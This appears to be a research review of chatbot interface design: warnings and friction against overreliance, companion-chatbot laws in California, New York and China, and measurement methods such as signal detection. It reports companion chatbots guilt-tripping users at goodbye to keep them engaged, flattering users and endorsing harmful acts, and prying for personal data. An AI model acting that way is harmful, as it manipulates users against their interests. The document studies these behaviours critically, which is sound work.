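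Two groups learned about these tactics beforehand, and two others got a warning when the monitor detected one. In each pair, one group only had to read a prompt to reflect, and the other had to respond to it. A fifth group got no help.

Without help, people went along with 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Plain warnings at the moment of detection reduced this to 53.7%, and no other version produced a significant reduction. When people had to write a response to the same timely warnings, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either plain warnings or no help. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the result doesn't show that requiring a response made the warnings less effective, but it gives designers little reason to require one.

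The warnings changed what people did but did not lead them to report more manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and awareness afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. People flagged only 4% of the flattering replies and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with flattery. Some may have seen no point in flagging something the dog had already pointed out. A count of how many people noticed a problem would not have shown the benefit of the warnings.

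Liao and Sundar's icon was also a plain warning, and it had almost no effect. One likely reason is that it only told people that information might be wrong, which is true of everything a chatbot writes, whereas the dog appeared when there was reason to doubt a particular reply. But being specific is not always enough. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which labeling products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. A monitor can also be wrong, and other research they cite found that mistaken warnings can steer people away from accurate information.

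### Putting the effort where the error is

Suppose Maya, the imaginary companion chatbot, recommends a dose of a painkiller. A ten-second delay would give the user time but no way to tell whether the dose is right. A box asking why the user trusts Maya would make them think, but mostly about Maya rather than the dose. The interface could instead show the maximum dose from the packet beside Maya's suggestion and ask whether the suggestion is within it. This takes about as long and lets the user notice if the dose is too high. Nobody has compared these three designs, but the experiments on mazes, plans and sources suggest that the third would work best.

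This friction would help less when there is no packet to check, as with a question about whether to leave a job. The user could still look for assumptions, as Ghosh and colleagues' participants did, and might notice that Maya has assumed they can live on their savings. Friction is unlikely to help much with a prediction that neither the user nor any source can check, and it may be better for the chatbot to indicate its uncertainty or decline to give a figure.

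The timing of a warning matters too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded security warnings that interrupted another task, but paid much more attention to the same warnings at a less demanding moment. For a chatbot, that moment might come when the user has finished reading and is about to copy the answer. They also cite security research in which features that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. People get used to a warning more slowly when its appearance changes, but if a chatbot questioned every recipe, users would probably still pay less attention when it questioned an answer about a painkiller.

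Users' preferences are a poor guide to which friction to choose. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, but looking for assumptions protected them better. Welzel and Vincent describe a study in which people preferred the more automated form of AI help because it was easier, even where it did less for their thinking. A company that keeps whichever version gets the highest satisfaction score could therefore remove the friction that was catching the most mistakes.

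## Laws that require reminders and breaks in companion chatbots

California, New York and China have each adopted rules about the interface of companion chatbots. The rules, all in force on 6 December 2026, chiefly require notices that the user is talking to software and reminders after hours of use. There is little direct evidence that the reminders work, and two researchers argue that they could hurt lonely users. Experiments give better support to rules that stop a chatbot from pleading with users who try to leave.

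### Three laws and a European duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that respond like a human, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that only do customer service or office work, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. A company must tell adults that its chatbot is not human only if the chatbot would otherwise mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was. The bill requires timed reminders only for users the company knows are minors. An adult who talks to Maya, which is openly a chatbot, might therefore never see the notice or the reminders. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, required reminders for all users.

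The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires companies to notify all users at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if it continues. The notice must state, in speech or writing, that the user is not communicating with a human, but it doesn't have to suggest a break.

China's Interim Measures cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), providers must make clear to all users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) also describes the two-hour reminder as applying to all users, but Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules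 for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes it as applying only to users who show signs of dependence.

| | California (SB 243) | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets an AI notice | Known minors, and anyone the chatbot might mislead | All users | All users |
| Timed reminder | Every three hours, for known minors: take a break, and this is not a human | Every three hours, for all users: this is not a human | Every two hours, for all users: watch the time |
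| Special rules for minors | Measures against sexual content | None in the notice rule | No virtual partners or relatives, parental consent under 14, and a minor mode with time-limit settings |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Regulators can issue warnings, suspend services and impose fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |
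| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 15 July 2026 |

All three laws also require companies to respond when a user talks about suicide. Individuals cannot sue under New York's law, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, which is also the source for the state's penalties. The dates for the American laws come from LexBlog.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. This rule covers the customer service bots that the other laws exempt, but it doesn't require companies to repeat the notice or suggest a break.

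California is replacing its reminders for minors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. From 1 July 2027, it limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change these limits. Companies must also turn off push notifications by default and repeat the AI notice periodically. Companies that don't determine users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, so the two-hour limit could also apply to some adults.

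The section that repeals the old rules sets no effective date, and new California laws normally take effect on 1 January. If the repeal does too, California may have neither the three-hour reminder nor the new time limits for the first half of 2027.

### Telling people what they already know

California's rule for adults and the European duty both aim to correct the mistaken belief that a chatbot is a person. This makes sense for a voice on the phone or a stranger's message, where people may not know whom they are dealing with, but less sense for an app that someone downloaded to talk to a chatbot. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, says in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that it would be a mistake to expect reminders to greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot.

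Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, answered this objection in an interview with Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*). He said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts the growing attachment. His argument resembles the theory of social habits, since the students who were polite to a computer in the 1990s also knew what it was. But if people respond socially to a machine even when they know it is one, it is unclear why reminding them should stop them.

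In an experiment that nearly tests this, Kleinert and colleagues found that labelling a partner as an AI made people feel less close to it. But the label changed what people believed about their partner, while Bores is talking about users who already know they are talking to an AI.

Repetition could also weaken the notice, as it may weaken permission prompts. A New York user who talks to Maya every day would see the same notice several hundred times a year. The small warning icon in Liao and Sundar's health chatbot had almost no effect even in a single session, although it warned about accuracy, not identity.

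### When a reminder might hurt

Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argue against these rules in a February 2026 opinion paper, "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky". According to The Independent's summary, users might be upset both by whatever led them to the chatbot and by being reminded that they are separate from the chatbot they are confiding in. The risk probably depends on the subject, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. The reminder may hurt someone who came to the chatbot out of loneliness, but it would do less harm in a less emotional conversation.

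Campos-Castillo also points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The worry is that a reminder could strengthen such a wish by stressing the gap between user and chatbot. One case can't show that reminders have this effect, and the paper predicts the effects of reminders through reasoning and doesn't measure them. Its authors call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they also want research on the wording.

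A reminder might also have the opposite effect from the one Bores hopes for. Some people find it easier to tell a machine than a person about painful subjects, apparently because they feel less judged. Suppose a user has just told Maya about a miscarriage and a notice appears saying that Maya is not human. The user might feel more alone, or might feel relieved that no person is listening and say more. This is an inference from experiments on how chatbots introduce themselves, none of which interrupted a conversation.

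New York's rule leaves little room for such differences. Read literally, it forbids a company to withhold the three-hour notice even from a user in distress. SB 1119 is more flexible because it sets no interval. It requires companies to repeat the notice "periodically" in extended conversations, in language suitable for a child. Companies could use that freedom to find out which timing and wording do the least harm, or to make the notice as easy to ignore as possible.

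### Whether people stop after two or three hours

New York's announcement, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, describes the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use". The theory behind break reminders is that people lose track of time and would stop if reminded. This theory doesn't depend on users mistaking the chatbot for a person, so the objection that they already know it's a machine doesn't apply.

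Online gambling sites have tested a similar kind of reminder. *Testing Normative and Self-Appraisal Feedback in an Online Slot-Machine Pop-Up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) examined 1.6 million sessions on a site that showed players a message after 1,000 games in a row. Of the players who saw a simple message, 0.67% stopped. With a fuller message, which compared their play with other people's and encouraged them to reflect on it, 1.39% stopped. The wording mattered, but nearly everyone kept playing. People chatting with a companion may find it easier to stop because they aren't chasing losses, or harder because they enjoy the company.

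The thresholds are also high. Someone who talks to Maya for 40 minutes at breakfast, lunch, dinner and bedtime has spent well over two hours with it that day and might never see a timed reminder under any of the three laws. SB 243 doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear whether a short pause resets the timer. In OpenAI's records, a small group of very heavy users accounted for much of the emotional conversation, and a rule based on unbroken hours will miss some of them.

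California's new daily limit would count all four of those conversations. It also doesn't depend on the user deciding to stop, which makes it much stronger friction than a reminder. But children can get around it. China already requires real-name registration for many apps, yet Just Security reports that minors there register with an adult's identity or phone number.

### What the chatbot says when users leave

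A chatbot may encourage people to stay even when a reminder encourages them to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six of the most popular companion apps. They found that more than a third of the chatbots' replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for going or hinting at something they would miss.

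The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The manipulative replies increased people's engagement after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low baseline, because people normally do little more once they have said goodbye. People seemed to stay out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers for the sake of a few more minutes of use.

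These experiments test manipulative farewells, the feature a law would regulate, in roughly the situation where they occur. The case for banning them is therefore better supported than the case for requiring reminders, which rests mostly on analogy. However, the experiments cover only what happens just after a goodbye and do not show that anyone became dependent.

California's SB 243 and New York's notice rule require reminders but don't address farewells. An app could show a New York adult the required notice after three hours and then, when the user says goodnight, have Maya reply that it will be lonely. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but the final law left this out.

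Newer rules more directly address chatbots that pressure users to stay or return. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that the child needs to come back often. Laws in Oregon and Washington, which take effect on 1 January 2027, restrict messages that simulate abandonment, also only for minors. China's Article 19 protects adults as well. When a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation.

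### Limiting dependence directly

China's Measures also target dependence itself. Article 8 bans pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Article 10 bars providers from making the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Xin (2026), a Fudan University researcher who compared a draft of the Measures with the New York and California laws, describes the American approach as procedural. It leaves adults to choose their own relationships with AI and steps in for extreme dangers such as suicide, while China tries to shape the relationship.

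That contrast is now less sharp for children. SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures against chatbots that express romantic interest in a child, flatter them excessively or encourage them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Part of the reasoning appears in a report on the bill by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), which cites Stanford research. In that research, AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, and flattery made users trust the AI more and want to use it again. If flattery brings people back, showing a notice beside a flattering reply does not remove the cause.

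Judging when someone has become dependent is much harder than checking whether a notice appeared. Just Security acknowledges that what looks like dependence to one person may be harmless comfort to another, and China's required safety assessment has no separate category for dependence. It is also uncertain which features cause dependence. In the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, neither voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on it.

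Faced with this uncertainty, the largest Chinese companies removed the feature. Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users, shut down user-made personas around the day the Measures took effect, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives. Others were angry at losing a companion they had talked to daily for two years, and some parents were relieved. The grief is good evidence that people were attached, but it doesn't show whether the attachment was bad for them. Smaller apps kept running, and ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to its own companion app, so some users may have switched apps.

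The Measures also affect what users disclose. They forbid services from generating content that draws out users' private information, which would cover chatbots like those Zhan and colleagues built. They also bar companies from training models on sensitive details in conversations without separate consent. But companies must ask users for information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. They must also respond when they find signs of dependence or crisis, which requires monitoring some of users' most private conversations.

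## How the effects of an interface can be measured

Researchers testing whether a reminder, a warm voice or a permission prompt works as its designers intend have to decide what to measure and whom to compare. Either choice can reverse a result. For example, an interface can reduce overreliance just by making people reject more answers, including correct ones.

### Counting disclosures

The simplest measure of disclosure is the share of turns in which the user gives personal data:

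*disclosure rate = turns containing personal data ÷ all turns*

A weighted version gives each turn a score *w*, which is zero if the turn contains no personal data and rises with the sensitivity of the data, and then averages the scores over all *n* turns:

*weighted disclosure = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ n*

Researchers can start from European data protection law when choosing the weights. It puts health, religion, political beliefs, ethnic origin and sexual orientation in a special category, and Karnam and colleagues built that distinction into their labels. Suppose ordinary data score 1 and special data score 5. In 100 turns with the plain text box, users give ordinary data 20 times and special data twice. In 100 turns with Maya, they give ordinary data 10 times and special data eight times. Maya has the lower disclosure rate (18% against 22%) but the higher weighted disclosure (0.50 against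 0.30 per turn). The weights are a matter of judgement, and the special category leaves out some sensitive data, such as bank passwords. Researchers should therefore set the weights before seeing the data and report the unweighted rate too.

Results also depend on the unit being counted. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for emotional overreliance in donated chats with the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Companionship has no wrong answers to count, so the paper defined overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens a person's own judgement. Signs of it appeared in 63.2% of conversations but only 9.8% of users' turns. An interface that prolongs conversations would raise the first figure even if signs were no more frequent per turn. The rate per turn can stay the same while people talk and disclose twice as much,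 an increase that a weekly total per person would show.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Two rates describe how people treat an AI system's output:

*overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs*

*underreliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs*

For agents, the equivalents are the share of overreach that users block and the share of required actions that the agent completes. The two measures in each pair need to be read together, because a user who refuses everything gets a perfect score on one and the worst possible score on the other.

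Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things that these rates mix up. One is discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones:

*d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, however trusting they are. The other is a general readiness to accept, which the criterion *c* measures:

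*c = −½ × [z(share of right outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted)]*

A lower *c* means that people accept more readily.

In a hypothetical example, an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Interface A is an ordinary chatbot, B adds friction such as a forced wait, and C shows the relevant source beside each answer. People who reject an answer work out their own and are right 60% of the time.

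| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 60 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 25% | 7.5% |
| d′ | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.69 |
| c | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.59 |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 78% | 84.8% |

With A, people accept 76 right answers and get 60% of the eight they rejected right, which makes 80.8.

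B cuts overreliance from 80% to 50%, but only by making people reject more answers. Its users are slightly worse than A's at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had kept A's d′ and become cautious enough to accept half the wrong answers, they would have accepted about 63 right ones, but they accepted 60. They are also less accurate than someone who accepts every answer, who would be right 80% of the time. B would still look like a success in a study that planted only wrong answers, because such a study can't measure how many right answers people reject. C's users reject more wrong answers than B's while accepting nearly as many right ones as A's.

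B does better than A when people alone are right more than about 73% of the time. If they were right 90% of the time, for example, final accuracy would be 87% with B and 83.2% with A. The same friction can therefore help experts and harm beginners. Final accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, which is hard to defend when one of them is a wrong dose of medicine.

A d′ from so few answers is very uncertain. With 20 wrong answers per interface, even the gap between A and C could be due to chance. If somebody accepts every right answer, *z* becomes infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can spot AI teammates, uses a common correction for this, which adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total.

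### What real decisions look like on these measures

An interface can change how readily people say that something is present without changing how well they can tell whether it is. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who got a recommendation, with or without extra explanation, needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people working alone. People who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation did not show this shift. Accuracy and d′, a measure of how well people distinguish the two cases, did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the shift. In a forensic laboratory, the same shift would mean more false matches. People who knew more about the task had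 a higher d′, but their threshold for saying that a theme was present was no different.

Acceptance is also an ambiguous measure, because someone who accepts an answer may have been about to give it anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines cases where the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, a d′ of only about 0.4. Their main mistake was ignoring good advice. These systems gave only a verdict or a probability, so the figures may not apply to a chatbot that can give arguments for its answer.

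Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of overreliance itself. Someone who follows advice that had a 95% chance of being right, and turns out to be wrong, has been unlucky rather than careless, but the formula counts it as overreliance. They compare people's actual score with three others: the best score anyone could get from the same information (*R*), the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as the participants did (*Rᵐ*), and the score from always following whichever of the human or the AI is better on average (*R₀*). If *B* is the participants' score, then:

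*reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)*

*discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)*

Suppose the four scores are R = 90, Rᵐ = 88, B = 84 and R₀ = 80. Reliance loss is 20% and discrimination loss is 40%. Changing how much people trust the AI overall could gain them at most two points, while helping them see *when* to trust it could gain four. However, researchers need each person's own answer before the advice appears, and asking for it is itself a form of friction.

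### What each kind of study can prove

| Design | What it can show | What it usually cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | That the interface caused a difference among the people and tasks tested | Whether the effect lasts or appears in everyday use |
| Product A/B test, in which a company gives random users different versions | That the interface caused a difference in real use | Whether the answers people accepted were wrong |
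| Donated records | What people did over months or years | Whether the interface caused it |
| Simulated users, played by a language model | How a system responds to many different messages | How people would respond to the system |

A/B tests seem the best of these methods, since they combine random assignment with ordinary use. But the company chooses what to count, and it can count clicks and minutes much more easily than mistakes. The easiest way to measure overreliance is to plant false medical advice, but a company can't ethically do that to customers who don't know about it.

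Donated records depend heavily on who agrees to donate. Nguyen and colleagues analysed chats from a survey of 303 people, of whom 167 agreed to share them. The researchers then removed purely role-play transcripts and people who sent only screenshots, which left 110 people. People can also behave differently because they know they are being watched, which is called an observer effect. Karnam and colleagues raise this problem with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a chatbot whose users knew that their chats would be shared. Even its heavy users averaged 2.6 turns per conversation, compared with 6.0 in the donated ChatGPT histories, though people may also have used the two services for different purposes.

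### Errors that random assignment does not remove

Many studies measure intentions because they are easier to collect than behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that overreliance is a behaviour, so a trust rating can't measure it. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that ask clarifying questions, shows how hard it is to infer overreliance from stated intentions. Of its 540 chatbot responses, 360 broke a constraint of the task, and participants rated how confident they would be in using each response unchanged. The researchers did not count acceptance as overreliance, partly because someone who asked for changes might have noticed the broken constraint or just wanted different wording.

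Participants may also behave as they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Researchers can reduce this by showing each person only one version of the interface. They can also withhold the study's purpose until afterwards, as Zhan and colleagues did with chatbots that pried for personal information. Neither method deals with novelty, because researchers can't tell a first reaction from a lasting effect in a single session.

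False disclosures matter most when one interface provokes more of them than another. If a blunt chatbot collects ten details per person and 40% are false, it gets six true ones. A gentle chatbot that collects seven details, 5% of them false, gets about 6.7 true ones.

Then there is the labelling. Zhan and colleagues measured how well their software agreed with a human coder using Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

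*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Their language model scored 0.82, while Presidio, an older Microsoft tool, scored 0.32. Results from different labelling methods are hard to compare. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million user messages, against 22% of turns in Karnam and colleagues' data. The two studies had different users, but they also used different categories and different models to apply them.

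Software that detects disclosures accurately on average can still show a difference between interfaces that doesn't exist. Suppose it catches 85% of real disclosures and wrongly flags 5% of other turns. If the true rates are 20% for the text box and 30% for Maya, it will report 21% and 29%, which is close enough. Now suppose the true rate is 20% for both, but Maya's users often play invented characters, so the software wrongly flags 15% of their other turns. It will again report 21% and 29%. Telling these cases apart requires hand-checking a sample from each interface, preferably by someone who doesn't know which interface a message came from.

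### Simulated users

Simulated users are poor substitutes for people in studies of disclosure, although they are cheap and don't tire. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave 451 people the same customer service tasks as 31 simulators. The simulators volunteered more information at the start, were more cooperative and seldom objected to the agent's errors. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of similarity to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulators wrote 37.5 words per message when searching for information, compared with 12.8 for real users. Giving the simulators examples of real, terse messages did not make them hard to tell apart from people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success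 rate could change by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

More fundamentally, random assignment doesn't work on a simulated person. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) note that a language model fills in whatever its instructions leave out. A model told to play a 30-year-old man may infer that he is lonely if it reads Maya's affectionate messages, but that he is busy if it gets the text box. Any difference in disclosure would then come partly from the model playing two different men.

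Lin and colleagues test for this by asking about something the interface could not have changed, and comparing the answers with a measure called total variation distance:

*TVD = ½ × the sum, over all possible answers, of |share giving that answer with Maya − share giving it with the text box|*

If 60% of simulated users say they live alone after talking to Maya and 40% say so after using the text box, the distance is 0.2. With real people assigned at random, the distance should differ from zero only by chance. Specifying relevant traits in advance reduced the distance between simulated groups, but adding less relevant traits sometimes increased it.

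Simulated users are more useful for testing the chatbot's side of the conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) describes *AnthroBench*, which measures 14 humanlike behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. A simulated user holds 960 five-turn conversations with each chatbot, and three other models label the replies. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a single-turn test would have missed many of them.

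The researchers also checked AnthroBench with 1,101 people, who each talked to a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to act either very humanlike or barely humanlike. People rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. Researchers can therefore use AnthroBench to test how a system prompt changes a model's manner. It doesn't measure whether people then disclose more or check the model's answers less, and the models it tested date from 2024.

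### Benchmarks and proposals for overreliance

The Rel-A.I. benchmark shows people the start of an AI's answer and asks whether they would use the full answer or look it up themselves. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) list human results for five subject areas. People relied on 83–90% of answers that began with strong certainty and 6–15% of those that began with weak certainty. Wording clearly affects reliance, but because people don't see the rest of the answer, the benchmark measures how readily they accept answers, not how well they catch mistakes. Wang and Hu also tried replacing the people with language models, and even the closest model was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. The models were fairly small and older, but Zhou and colleagues found that models with greater general ability aren't reliably better simulators.

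Older measures of reliance assume that an AI gives one piece of advice. The "switch fraction" is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, "weight of advice" shows how far they move:

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)*

Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI suggest 200 and settles on 150 has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5, because they moved halfway toward it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues argue that such measures fail for chatbots, whose influence builds up over many turns and whose replies can be partly right. They suggest tracking how much of a chatbot's text survives into the user's final draft, how often users open its sources, and how reliably they accept correct content and reject errors planted by researchers. The amount of surviving text measures adoption rather than overreliance, since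 copying a correct paragraph isn't a mistake.

They also propose judging advice by its outcome, days or weeks later if necessary. Overreliance would then mean relying on the AI and failing to get the result one wanted. This definition suits questions about careers or relationships, which have no answer key, but it has the flaw Guo and colleagues identified, which is that sensible advice can end badly.

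Behaviour during a task may give earlier warning of overreliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links people's logged actions to how much planted misinformation they accepted. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the 77 participants did a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who relied too much often pasted whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly, while the others read it carefully. A product could detect such habits without knowing which answers were wrong, though an expert in a hurry might also paste whole paragraphs.

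### Crossing two interfaces with two models

Most of the studies described so far varied either the interface or the model. Zhan and colleagues varied both system prompts and models, but only within a single conversation per person. A stronger design would randomly assign people to the text box or Maya, and to an ordinary model or one trained to admit doubt, and follow all four groups for several weeks. With participants' consent to occasional errors, the researchers could plant harmless ones, such as a wrong release date for a film, and correct them later. Invented results for overreliance might look like this:

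| | Text box | Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40% | 60% |
| Model trained to admit doubt | 20% | 55% |

The interaction term is the difference between the two differences:

*interaction = (55 − 20) − (60 − 40) = 15 percentage points*

Training reduces overreliance by 20 percentage points in the text box but by only 5 with Maya, perhaps because Maya's warmth makes users pay less attention to the admissions of doubt. If the last figure had been 40%, training would have helped equally in both, and the interaction would have been zero. A large interaction would mean that researchers can't predict how well the model's training works in another product by testing the model in a plain text box.

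An average across all questions can completely hide an interface's effect. When Wang and Hu varied the specialty that an AI claimed to have, one simulated user relied on a "mathematics" AI and a "law" AI about equally overall. But it relied on an AI 13.3 points more, on average, when the claimed specialty matched the question.

With four equal groups, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. An interaction measured in percentages can also shrink or disappear when the percentages are converted to z-scores, so researchers should choose the scale in advance.

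Following people for weeks would show whether Maya's effect grows with familiarity or fades as the novelty wears off. But if people who dislike the text box leave in the second week, those who remain would no longer be comparable with Maya's users. The researchers would need to keep measuring the people who stopped using the product, or at least report how many left each group and what they were like at the start.

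## Whether interface design belongs among the tools of alignment

A company whose users believe too many wrong answers can retrain the model, redesign the product around it, or both. Alignment research has mostly concerned the model, but there is a good case for also including the design of the parts of the interface that people use to instruct an AI system, correct it and check its work. The case is weaker for a confusing share button, which would cause the same trouble in an app with no AI. Experiments on warm and flattering chatbots complicate the question, because a choice that seems to affect only presentation can change what a model asserts.

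### Eight cases side by side

| Case | What differed | What moved | Was the model the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | A partner's label, AI or human | Length of answers: 182 to 198 words | Yes, the label did not depend on who wrote the replies |
| Zhan and colleagues | Hidden instructions to seek personal details | Details given: almost none in most conversations, to some from 39 of 40 people with one prying chatbot | Yes, but its replies changed |
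| Karnam and colleagues | Whether users treated ChatGPT as a companion | Turns with personal data: 18–20% to over 35% | No, the records span several models |
| Nezhad and colleagues | A panel that held back sensitive messages | Students who used it to replace or remove details: 0 to 8 of 10 | Yes |
| Köbis and colleagues | A dial in place of written rules | Honest requests: about 75% to 15% | No language model, only a simple program |
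| Anthropic's planted command | 50 or more earlier permission prompts | Refusals: about 17% to 5% | Not relevant, because Anthropic supplied the command |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Warnings at the moment of manipulation | Manipulative recommendations followed: 71.7% to 53.7% | Yes, with a script |
| Reminder laws | Notices and break reminders | No direct measurement | Yes |

Except in the ChatGPT records, these results did not require a different model. They all depended on a person reading, answering or clicking something, so testing the model alone would have missed them. The sizes aren't strictly comparable because the results measure different outcomes, such as longer answers and dishonest requests. Still, the largest shifts came where the interface gave people a new question to answer or a new option to choose, and the smallest came from a label.

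The cases differ in whether anyone was worse off. Sixteen extra words about a treasured memory hurt nobody, but whoever pays for an inflated die-roll report loses money. The cases also differ in whether the AI's replies changed. Nezhad and colleagues' panel changed what people sent to GPT-4o but not how it replied to a given message, whereas Zhan and colleagues' instructions did change the replies.

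### Alignment as an outcome for people

Whether such effects count as alignment depends on what an AI system should be aligned with. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and listed six possible targets: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want), informed preferences (what they would want if they were rational and well informed), interests, and values.

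Suppose a user says goodnight to Maya, Maya replies that it will be lonely, and the user stays for another hour. Maya has ignored an instruction, satisfied a revealed preference, and probably acted against the user's interests by delaying their sleep. A designer would see a success if they judged alignment by revealed preferences, but a failure if they judged it by interests.

If alignment concerns outcomes for people, and a new interface changes those outcomes while the model stays the same, then whether the system is aligned depends on more than the model. This is the argument for including interface design among the tools of alignment.

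Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, ask how users can align an AI while they are using it, instead of how developers can train it beforehand. They divide the job into three parts:

- Specification alignment means agreeing on what the AI should do. Before it writes a to-do app, a coding assistant could state which features it plans to include.
- Process alignment means agreeing on how the AI should do it. The assistant could name the software libraries it will use and let the user change them.
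- Evaluation alignment means helping the user to verify and understand the result, for instance by running the app in a safe test environment.

The cases on delegation and reliance fit this scheme well. Köbis and colleagues' dial let people specify an outcome but gave them no say over the process. Permission prompts do give people that say, and Liao and Sundar's check button supports evaluation.

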